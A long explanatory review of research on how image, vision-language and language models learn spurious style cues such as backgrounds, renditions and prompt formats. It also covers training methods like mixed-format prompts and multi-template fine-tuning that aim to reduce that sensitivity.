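Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy (last row), so the loss of borderline pictures such as collages, which the filter had also discarded, can't explain the drop.

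Training on more photographs did not make up for the lack of other styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on a random web sample, at every training-set size.

Most of CLIP's skill with sketches therefore comes from having trained on sketches. Some of it carries over from photographs, since 17.8% is far above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The source of the skill hardly matters to someone who wants to classify sketches, but it matters a great deal for a style that the web doesn't contain, such as the output of a new kind of camera.

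### Which combinations a model needs to see

Removing every rendition removes both the style and every pairing of that style with an object. A model might need only some of those pairings. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats might be able to recognise a sketch of a dog.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles. All the mixtures included photographs of every class and were similar in size. The other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles) came from DomainNet, one of the DomainBed datasets. The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

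| Added to the photographs | Without the other four styles | With the other four styles |
|---|---|---|
| No sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| Sketches of the tested classes too | not reported here | 44.3% |

Greater variety in the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by about 10 points, even when the model had never trained on a sketch. More surprisingly, training on sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the other classes (second row).

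Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of, say, 50 classes, the model can learn that a sketch always belongs to those 50. The additional data then creates a new spurious correlation between style and label. Sketches of classes outside the list of answers can't mislead the model in this way, and they raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points. (These sketches came from a different dataset, which may account for some of the gain.)

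Doodles were an exception. A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7% of doodles when its training data included doodles of the same class, but only 1.7% when it did not. Removing every mention of style from the captions did not help. The network processed doodles using noticeably different features from those it used for other styles, so what it had learned about dogs from photographs and paintings apparently did little to help it recognise a doodle of a dog.

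No particular number of styles was enough. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some improved accuracy considerably, others hardly changed it and a few slightly lowered it. The effect depended on how the new style related to the tested one. Their training sets had between about half a million and 10 million pictures, so the original CLIP may need a different mixture. In their experiments, though, even the best mixture without sketches of the tested classes scored 7 points lower than the one that included them.

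### Spurious links in web pictures

People photograph polar bears on snow far more often than on grass, and a larger collection of these photographs will have the same imbalance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, measured the effect with CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested a CLIP model. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, provided that the two differed by more than 5 percentage points. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

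Other CLIP models had the same weakness. The table compares models of one design trained on different web collections.

| Training pairs | Usual background | Unusual background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million (LAION) | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| 2 billion (LAION) | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Over 1 billion, heavily filtered (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| 2 billion, heavily filtered (DFN) | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

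Training on five times as many pairs reduced the gap by less than 2 points, whereas careful filtering nearly halved it, even with a collection smaller than the larger LAION set. This comparison can't show whether the filtered sets have more animals in unusual places or just better captions. Larger models also had smaller gaps. Among those trained on the 2 billion LAION pairs, the gap was 20.0 points for a small model and 10.6 for the largest.

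Only part of the gap comes from the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals, put them on plain grey and cropped the pictures. For one CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so backgrounds probably account for about 6 or 7 of the 15 points. The remaining gap suggests that the animals in the "unusual" photographs are harder to recognise anyway. One likely reason, described in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), is that many of those animals are camouflaged, while some of the "usual" pictures have a white background. The paper also found duplicates and pictures with no visible animal.

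Wang and colleagues also report that many ImageNet-trained networks had smaller gaps than CLIP models, but the comparison is biased against CLIP because the pictures were chosen for their effect on a CLIP model. *From What to How* (2025) found the opposite with misleading pictures based on ImageNet's weaknesses. These included 50 of the spurious features found by Neuhaus and colleagues, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds, and CLIP was misled less than ordinary classifiers. It did worse with words that have two meanings, such as "crane", and with writing inside the picture. Each kind of model seems to learn the spurious links in its own training data.

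Wang and colleagues also proved that CLIP's training objective can favour the background. In their simplified model, a picture has one content number and one style number. The content averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of variance σ_c². The style averages μ or −μ, with noise of variance σ_s², and matches the label in a share p of the training pairs. If p is close to 1, the dataset is large and the style signal is strong enough, the error rate on pictures whose background points to the wrong class is at least about

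1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ_c² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ_c²)²σ_c² + (2μp − 1)²σ_s²],

and Φ(κ) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below κ. With μ = 2, σ_c = 1, σ_s = 0.5 and p almost 1, κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%. A similar formula gives at least 98% accuracy when the background points to the right class.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, each usually shown on its own background colour. Captions that named the colour made the model no more robust to new colours than ordinary training did, even though they gave it a separate word for the colour.

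### Misleading cues in questions about pictures

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, train on even broader data than CLIP. Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, searched for spurious correlations that such models had picked up without anyone planting them:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors.
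2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a misleading cue might explain. It proposed 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of these, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them. If an umbrella had made the model call a sunny day rainy, for example, both sets would show sunny weather, but only one would have umbrellas.
4. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

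This left 124 kinds of cue, each with one original picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue. The most common kinds were a conspicuous object that drew attention from the object being classified and an object that often appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking.

Fifteen models from 2025 or earlier scored between 17.3% and 35.0% on the original pictures, where random guessing would give 40.7%. They scored between 24.0% and 50.5% on the generated pictures, and between 68.4% and 85.1% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Every original question was one that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes, which helps explain the scores below chance. The scores therefore don't measure how common such errors are. The 124 cases make up about 0.2% of the questions that Yang and colleagues started with, although their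 strict selection will have missed others.

Telling a model to watch for misleading cues helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues split the cases so that no cue in the test had appeared in training, and averaged the results over five such splits. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

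| Fine-tuned on | Original pictures with new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

A small Llama model improved from 41.6% to 80.0% in the same way. Each test had only about 25 original pictures, so one answer changed the score by about 4 points, but the gains are far too large to be chance. They are good evidence that training on many kinds of misleading cue can protect a model against kinds that were not in its training data. The advantage of generated pictures over original ones is harder to interpret, because there were ten times as many generated pictures. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share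 of cues in it. A higher share raised accuracy on new cues but lowered it on ordinary questions.

It is unclear what the model learned, because it lost 14 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on such shortcuts for much of their usual accuracy. Fine-tuning may also have taught a new shortcut. In every generated training picture the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could improve by avoiding the answer that the most conspicuous object suggested. On ordinary questions, that answer is often right. Training on umbrellas in both sunshine and rain would remove this shortcut, because the model would have to use the sky to answer.

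## Do language models respond to the style of a prompt in the same way?

A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt. Most tests of such models put every question into a fixed layout, or template. The question is the content. The separators, capital letters, field names and phrasing around it are style, provided they don't change what the prompt asks. Here is one question in three formats:

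| Format | Prompt |
|---|---|
| A | `Question: Which animal lays eggs? Options: (A) cow (B) hen. Choice:` |
| B | `QUESTION - Which animal lays eggs? OPTIONS - [1] cow [2] hen. CHOICE -` |
| C | `Pick the animal that lays eggs from this list: i) cow, ii) hen.` |

Formats A and B differ only in separators, casing and numbering, while C also changes the phrasing. The right answer is the hen in all three, although a model may write it as "B", "2" or "ii".

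The other terms also apply to prompts. A template can be treated as an environment, since all the questions written in it share one style. Accuracy with the worst template roughly corresponds to worst-group accuracy, and training on many templates is a form of augmentation. Counterfactual invariance is easier to test in prompts than in photographs, because a program can replace a colon with a dash cleanly, while pasting in a new background leaves rough edges.

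### Measuring the spread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced the best-known measurement, FormatSpread. It starts from a set of rules for building formats. Each field has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules vary the separators, spacing, casing and numbering but keep the field names, so that all the resulting formats mean the same thing. For a random sample of these formats,

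spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread can manage with 40,000, using half to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. The search for the best repeats three steps:

1. For every format, draw a random accuracy from the range that its results so far make plausible.
2. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
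3. Update that format's range.

The search for the worst format picks the lowest draw instead. With about 51,000 answers, this procedure came within 1 point of the sample's true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier. Across 53 tasks, the open model LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread in accuracy of 17.1 points and a largest spread of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a largest spread of 56.2, but it was scored differently. In one task, a smaller LLaMA-2 model classified passages by which of four kinds of stereotype they contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. This example is extreme. Among single changes to a format, 11% moved accuracy by 5 points or more under one scoring method and 24% did under another.

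The effects were also hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a prompt's format in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three accuracies were in random order. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

Spreads are difficult to compare between tests that sample different numbers of formats, because adding formats can raise the spread but never lower it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of the tasks.

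### Wrong answers and badly scored answers

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. If the correct option is "B", the hen, a program that accepts only the letter may mark "the hen" wrong. A format that prompts the model to write out the animal's name will then seem to make it less accurate. Other programs ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it assigns to the listed options, but the most probable option may not be the answer the model would have written.

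*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. It scored the answers both with such programs and with another language model, which judged whether each answer had the right meaning. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the language model was the judge. The paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This criticism applies to the FormatSpread results, which came from both kinds of older scoring.

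But average accuracy can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. In the same study, human annotators also checked the answers to 300 questions, and only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the rest, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On a set of hard science questions, only 52% had the same verdict under every template.

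Spread misses this because it counts only net changes. If one format makes a model fail on ten questions and another makes it fail on ten different ones, the spread is zero. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, therefore divide the variation in correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. V_item is the variation between questions in how often the model gets them right, and V_prompt is the average variation between versions of the same question.

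Suppose a model scores 80% with every format. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the model always gets the same 80% of questions right, all of this variance is V_item. If it gets each question right in 80% of the formats, all of it is V_prompt. The spread in accuracy between formats is zero in both cases, but the model meets the definition of invariance only in the first. In the tests, V_prompt made up as much as half of the total variance for some models. This is an upper limit on the effect of the prompt, because each version was run only once and some models give different answers to the same prompt.

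*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from four models. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. A template could help with one question and hurt with another, and this interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. Choosing a good template therefore can't remove most of the problem.

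### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice tests by adding typing errors and stray spaces, padding the prompt with extra characters, adding context such as a persona, or paraphrasing the question. In a sample of the altered questions, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

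| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The numbers after the open models' names are their sizes, in billions of adjustable values. Paraphrasing did little harm to most models' performance, perhaps because a language model wrote the paraphrases in the standard prose that such models handle best. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

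Larger effects still occur. Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples. Across 30 characters, the scores of three small open models on MMLU, a widely used exam in many subjects, varied by 18.3 to 29.4 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, so "?" was unusually bad, perhaps because it already has a meaning. By choosing the separator, Su and colleagues could make any of the models they compared rank first.

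Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had a language model write ten new versions of each, for 132,000 prompts in all. A second model answered them and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction they calculated the mean and the standard deviation of the 11 scores, and fitted the line

mean = 93.6 − 1.08 × standard deviation,

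which accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. Instructions with high average scores thus tended to have steady ones. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but arithmetic may explain much of it. Suppose ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 30. That one failure lowers the mean from 90 to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 17, so occasional failures produce the same pattern whatever their cause. The law also compares instructions given to one model, so it can't show that better models are steadier. And some of the new versions added ambiguity or irrelevant background, which goes beyond style.

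In narrower tests, the accuracy of several recent models has barely changed with the style of the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One prompt just asked the question, another assigned the role of an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and a third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this high have little room to vary, but two small models that scored around 60% showed no significant differences either, although Ku could not rule out differences of 2 points for them.

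On *CombEval* (2026), a set of counting problems, GPT-5.5's score fell by only 0.76% when it had to answer both of two equivalent wordings correctly to get credit, while weaker models' scores fell more.

Newer models still fail with particular prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given a standard legal prompt with solved examples, answered "yes" for 304 of 308 contract clauses, though only about half called for it. The model recovered with a simpler prompt without examples, getting 143 of 154 cases right on the task where the comparison was made, but that prompt differed in more than layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared prose, tables and other layouts in very long prompts and found that none was reliably best. Plain text was worst for Claude Haiku at one length and best for Claude Sonnet 5 at another.

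### Size, instruction tuning and reasoning

Larger models are often less sensitive to the style of a prompt, but size alone doesn't remove the sensitivity. Averaged over the four kinds of change in Brittlebench, Llama 3.1 lost 11.5 points at 8B and 5.7 at 70B. The Qwen models' losses didn't fall steadily with size. They were 4.6 points at 4B, 6.6 at 8B and 3.6 at 32B. *dQwen3.5* (2026) found that changing the markers around a programming task mattered more for small models than for large ones. But when Su and colleagues changed the separator in a test of everyday knowledge, the spread was 29.1 points for the 8B Llama and 40 for the 70B one.

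Greater size may even make models more sensitive to rewording in some tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied vision-language models that score a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. Larger models tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning before scoring made GPT-5.1 less sensitive and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

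Instruction tuning is further training on written requests paired with good responses. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in models with and without it. Sadrieh reviewed later work and concludes that instruction tuning raises average accuracy but leaves most of the sensitivity in place. This may be too pessimistic about averages, because Hua and colleagues used better scoring and found that instruction-tuned models were steadier, though their result doesn't contradict the finding about individual answers.

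### Answering by sentence pattern

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest parallel to the cow on grass. It examines whether a model can learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern (its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech) with a subject area.

The researchers took facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as a city and its country or a book and its author, and wrote each type of fact in its own sentence pattern. A sentence about a country might read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They avoided phrases such as "is located in", which would reveal the type of fact. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 such sentences and tested whether it could supply Y.

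The test used each pattern for its usual type of fact and also for a different type, much like moving the cow to a beach. It also replaced words with synonyms, words with the opposite meaning or random words, and paraphrased the sentence with a different pattern. The table shows accuracy for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Usual type of fact | Different type of fact |
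|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Reversing the meaning hardly changed accuracy as long as the pattern was familiar, but using the pattern of another type of fact cut accuracy by more than half. Accuracy dropped similarly in the smaller models. It was also low with random words, so the pattern alone was not enough.

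The sentences in the experiment were so neutral that the pattern was often the best clue to which fact was required. If a sentence says only that a person is associated with something, the answer could be a birthplace or an occupation, and a model that uses the pattern to decide has learned something useful about the training data. The experiment shows clearly that models can learn to link patterns with kinds of fact, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on the pattern over the words when the words state plainly which fact is required.

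Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using templates from a public instruction-tuning collection. When the models judged the sentiment of short messages, with synonyms in the template, accuracy fell from 85% on familiar templates to 48% on unfamiliar ones for OLMo 2, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. The model had therefore already failed on the "unfamiliar" templates, so some drop was to be expected whatever the cause. They also acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o trained on this collection.

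### Which of two features a model learns

A fine-tuning experiment can also link two features completely in training and then separate them in testing. If every passage in one category is computer code with Spanish text and every passage in the other is English prose, both the language and the type of text predict the category perfectly. After training on such passages, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, classifies Spanish prose and English code by language.

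The same test works for any pair of features that can be combined freely in a passage, and repeating it with 37 features gives each a *strength*. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the category indicated by feature A when features A and B disagree. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and their average over the two kinds of conflicting passage is roughly

s_A − s_B,

where s_A and s_B are the strengths. If A has a strength of 5 and B a strength of 2, the model favours A's category by odds of about e³, or 20 to 1. Strengths fitted without a given pair correctly predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases.

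Features that run through the whole text, such as its language or a spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest. The presence of lies or harmful advice was among the weakest. In one case, the categories differed in both truthfulness and the use of "I", and the model classified passages by the use of "I" even when every sentence in a test passage was absurdly false. This resembles the image networks that used a digit and ignored the vehicle below it, but strength only summarises which feature the model used and doesn't explain why.

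Exceptions helped, as they do with images. Adding one of the missing combinations, such as English code labelled as code, led the model to classify the remaining combination correctly for 69% of pairs. The effect depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the data, which fits the memorisation account better than the statistical skew account, where the share matters. The passages were machine-written and the code had only light checking, so individual rankings may not hold up.

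### Where the analogy breaks down

In Waterbirds, anyone can measure the link between background and label by counting how many waterbirds are on water. In the last two experiments, the researchers set the link between style and label themselves. Measuring such a link is usually impossible for a pretrained language model, because developers seldom publish the training text, which can run to trillions of words and pieces of words, and most of it has no labels. Nobody can say what share of passages with a colon after "answer" went with a particular answer, so the formulas for skew can't be applied.

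It is therefore often unclear why a bad format causes a failure. The format may have gone with certain answers in training (a correlation shift), or it may have been rare (a diversity shift). GPT-5.4's run of "yes" answers looks more like a correlation shift. The erratic effects of small changes in FormatSpread look more like a diversity shift, since a spurious background usually pushes an image model's answer in a consistent direction. Confirming either explanation would require the training data.

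The other difficulty is that phrasing can carry meaning. Medical vocabulary suggests the reader is a clinician, "urgent" suggests a short answer would be better, and a request for a letter needs a different kind of answer from a request for an explanation. A model that ignored these cues would be as unhelpful as a ripeness detector that ignored colour. Xie and colleagues found that technical terms and explicit directions were associated with high, consistent scores, and that rewriting prompts to include them reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. But "validate function parameters" is a more precise request than "check the inputs", so the rewriting changed content as well as style.

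Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, go further and treat prompt wording as a way of controlling how a model interprets its input. They kept each example fixed and changed what the prompt emphasised, for instance asking a model to judge two sentences with attention to whether they contradict each other. Such prompts changed which labels the models chose and which evidence they used. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user meant by the emphasis. For a factual question, a reasonable requirement is that the facts in the answer stay the same while its tone, length and level of detail may change. (A user's own opinion is a harder case, because it is meaningful but should not alter the facts.)

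Unlike a photograph, a prompt can also include a description of its own style. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU rose by 14.2 points when Su and colleagues stated in the prompt which character separated the examples.

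## Does showing a language model many prompt formats make it steadier?

Training an image model on many styles can make it less dependent on any one of them. *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the solved examples in a prompt, and cites invariant risk minimization as one of its inspirations. Its method, Mixture of Formats, gives each example a different format instead of the single format used in an ordinary prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to rewrite each example in yet another format.

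### Mixed formats within a prompt

Ngweta and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets with four models: Falcon 11B, two versions of Llama 2 13B, and Llama 3 70B. For each dataset they made ten ordinary prompts and ten mixed ones, each with five solved examples, and measured the spread (the best prompt's accuracy minus the worst's). The table gives Llama 3 70B's accuracy range and spread, in points, on six of the datasets.

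| Task | Ordinary prompts | Spread | Mixed prompts | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of stereotype (task280) | 81.1–86.0% | 4.9 | 88.0–90.0% | 2.0 |
| Types of stereotype (task317) | 13.9–22.9% | 9.0 | 71.2–79.5% | 8.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences (task1347) | 24.8–52.4% | 27.6 | 46.4–53.5% | 7.1 |
| Logical relation of two sentences (task1612) | 62.4–83.9% | 21.5 | 78.7–85.1% | 6.4 |
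| Type of tweet (task1502) | 44.3–66.6% | 22.3 | 47.9–63.9% | 16.0 |
| Counting words that contain a letter (task161) | 47.2–50.7% | 3.5 | 47.5–51.2% | 3.7 |

Sentence similarity is the clearest success. Its spread fell from 27.6 points to 7.1, almost entirely because the worst prompt improved. The spread for tweets also narrowed, but partly because the best prompt got worse.

On task317, Llama 3 70B's accuracy more than tripled but its spread across formats barely changed, so this gain is not invariance. With ordinary prompts, the three smaller models averaged 50% to 58% on this task, while Llama 3 70B averaged only 15%. It seems unlikely that the largest model was that much worse at the task itself, so it may have been answering in a form that the scoring program rejected, which the mixed examples happened to correct.

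Results varied across models and datasets. Llama 2 13B's spread on task280 fell by 46%, but ordinary prompts sometimes had the smaller spread. Besides the slight difference on task161 in the table, Ngweta and colleagues name three such cases, each with a different model and dataset. Average accuracy rose in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset they report and fell in the other 8, by as much as 8.5 points for Falcon on task1612. They don't know why the method fails on some datasets, and they didn't test the rewriting instruction separately from the mixed examples.

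Some of the drop in spread may come from how the spread was measured. Ten ordinary prompts can have ten quite different formats, but ten mixed prompts each contain several formats, so they probably resemble one another more. A model could then show a smaller spread even if it were just as sensitive to format as before.

The parallel with vision is also loose. Training on varied pictures changes a network's weights, but Mixture of Formats does not, so the benefit lasts only while the mixed examples are in the prompt. The examples in an ordinary prompt also share one format, so there is no spurious correlation between format and answer within the prompt to break. At most, the mixture shows the model that formats vary, which would help against diversity shift but not correlation shift.

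### Many wordings of one task

Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it usually puts every example of a task into a single template. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used ten language models to write prompts for each task, with 400 prompts for training and another 50 kept for testing. During training, it picks a prompt at random, uses it for a few updates and then picks another. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B over five tests of reasoning and reading.

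| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| The most accurate training prompt | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| 400 prompts | 87.5% | 1.3 |

About ten good prompts often gave most of the benefit. However, the test was fairly easy, because its 50 prompts, though new, came from the same ten language models and covered the same tasks as the training prompts.

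Training a model on one template sometimes makes it depend on that template. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) describes a case in which the task was to name the kind of data in a table's column. A model tuned on one template still did worse on two others. Training with three varied templates narrowed the gap and, with a third of the original data, matched the accuracy of ordinary single-template training.

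*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training with a single prompt template can also reduce error on other versions of the prompt. Twelve models were trained to draw samples from a probability distribution described in the prompt, then tested on four versions of the prompt. Every model had a smaller error on its worst version after training than on its best version before training. However, one small Qwen model had an error of 1.10 when the prompt stated the distribution as structured data, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for the other versions.

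### New tasks with new templates

*When Punctuation Matters*, by Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, compared four methods for making models less sensitive to prompt format. It covered eight models and 52 tasks, but the prompts differed mainly in small details such as separators. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) ran a harder test in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, changing the task as well as the prompt. Their templates differed in wording and structure. They trained four models on 48 datasets covering question answering, summarizing, sentiment and topics, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, such as choosing the likelier cause of an event.

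Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of using several templates that people had written for each dataset. A *batch* is the group of examples used to compute one update of the model's weights.

- Use one template per dataset and ignore the rest.
- Use all the templates, shuffled at random.
- Put every version of an example into the same batch.
- Use one template per batch, and a different one in another batch.

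The table shows the score with the worst template, averaged over the 11 test datasets. The score measures how much the model's written answer overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two rows add a penalty, explained below.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
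| All templates, shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All versions in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

Training on many templates clearly raised the worst score for three of the models. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because five passes through the single-template data raised the 1B Llama's worst score only to 0.242. The exception was the 8B Llama, which was already the steadiest model after single-template training. Most of the other methods lowered its worst score.

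Even where training helped, much of the sensitivity to prompt format remained. When trained with one template per batch, the 1B Llama scored 0.634 with the best template and 0.363 with the worst, a gap of about half its average score. Averaged over the four models, the gap was 40% to 57% of the average score, depending on the method.

Sadrieh and Štefánik found even smaller gains when they scored each model on which of the listed answers it rated most probable, regardless of what it would have written. Using one template per batch raised the 1B Llama's accuracy with the worst template from 40.3% to 41.8%, and left the 0.6B Qwen's at about 43%. So the small models probably learned mostly to write their answers in the expected form, not to choose better ones. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer scoring what the model writes, because a model in real use has to answer without a list of candidates. That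 is a fair reason, but their preferred measure doesn't separate choosing the wrong answer from failing to write the answer in the expected form.

Sadrieh's thesis on prompt-agnostic models uses the same datasets and examines the number of templates separately from the choice of templates. On the two small models, accuracy and steadiness generally improved as the number of templates per dataset rose from one to about six, and most of the gain came from the first few. Choosing a single good template was unreliable. The best template for the small Llama was also the best for the small Qwen on only about 30% of datasets, and no single template did as well as training on all the templates.

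Training on many templates also helped more with new examples of the training tasks, in familiar templates, than with unseen tasks, so much of the benefit comes from having trained on the same templates used in the test. Image models showed a similar pattern, as most of CLIP's skill at recognising sketches came from the sketches in its training data.

### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh and Štefánik investigated why the grouping of templates might matter. Each training batch produces a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change to every weight. They formatted the same examples with each template, calculated a separate gradient for each version, and compared the gradients.

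Suppose a model has three weights. One template's gradient is (2, 1, −1) and another's is (2, −1, 1). The two gradients match on the first weight and cancel on the other two, so their average is (2, 0, 0). Each gradient has length √6, or about 2.45, while the average has length 2, about 18% shorter.

The two Llama models showed conflicts of about this size. At least two templates disagreed on the sign of the update for 57% of the weights in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, and averaging lost 18% to 20% of the update's length. Disagreement was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the prompt's raw text. Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that putting every version of an example into one batch forces the model to compromise between competing updates. They recommend using one template per batch or shuffling all the templates.

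Disagreement on 57% to 64% of the weights is far less than chance would predict. If five gradients had random signs, at least two would disagree on about 94% of the weights. The paper's own scores aren't strong evidence against putting all versions in one batch either. For three of the four models, doing so gave a slightly higher worst-template score than using one template per batch. The thesis prefers shuffling to both because it gave the highest accuracy of these schedules on three of the four models. Its ranking may differ because it trained mostly on a subset of the templates. The schedule seems to matter less than having several templates at all.

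Better evidence that the conflicts do harm comes from removing them. Sadrieh adapted a technique for merging separately trained models:

1. Calculate a gradient for each template.
2. Set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
3. For each weight, keep the sign with the larger total across templates.
4. Average only the entries that have that sign.

If three templates have entries of +3, +1 and −2 for some weight, the ordinary average is 0.67. The positive entries have the larger total, so the merged value leaves out the −2 and is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2.

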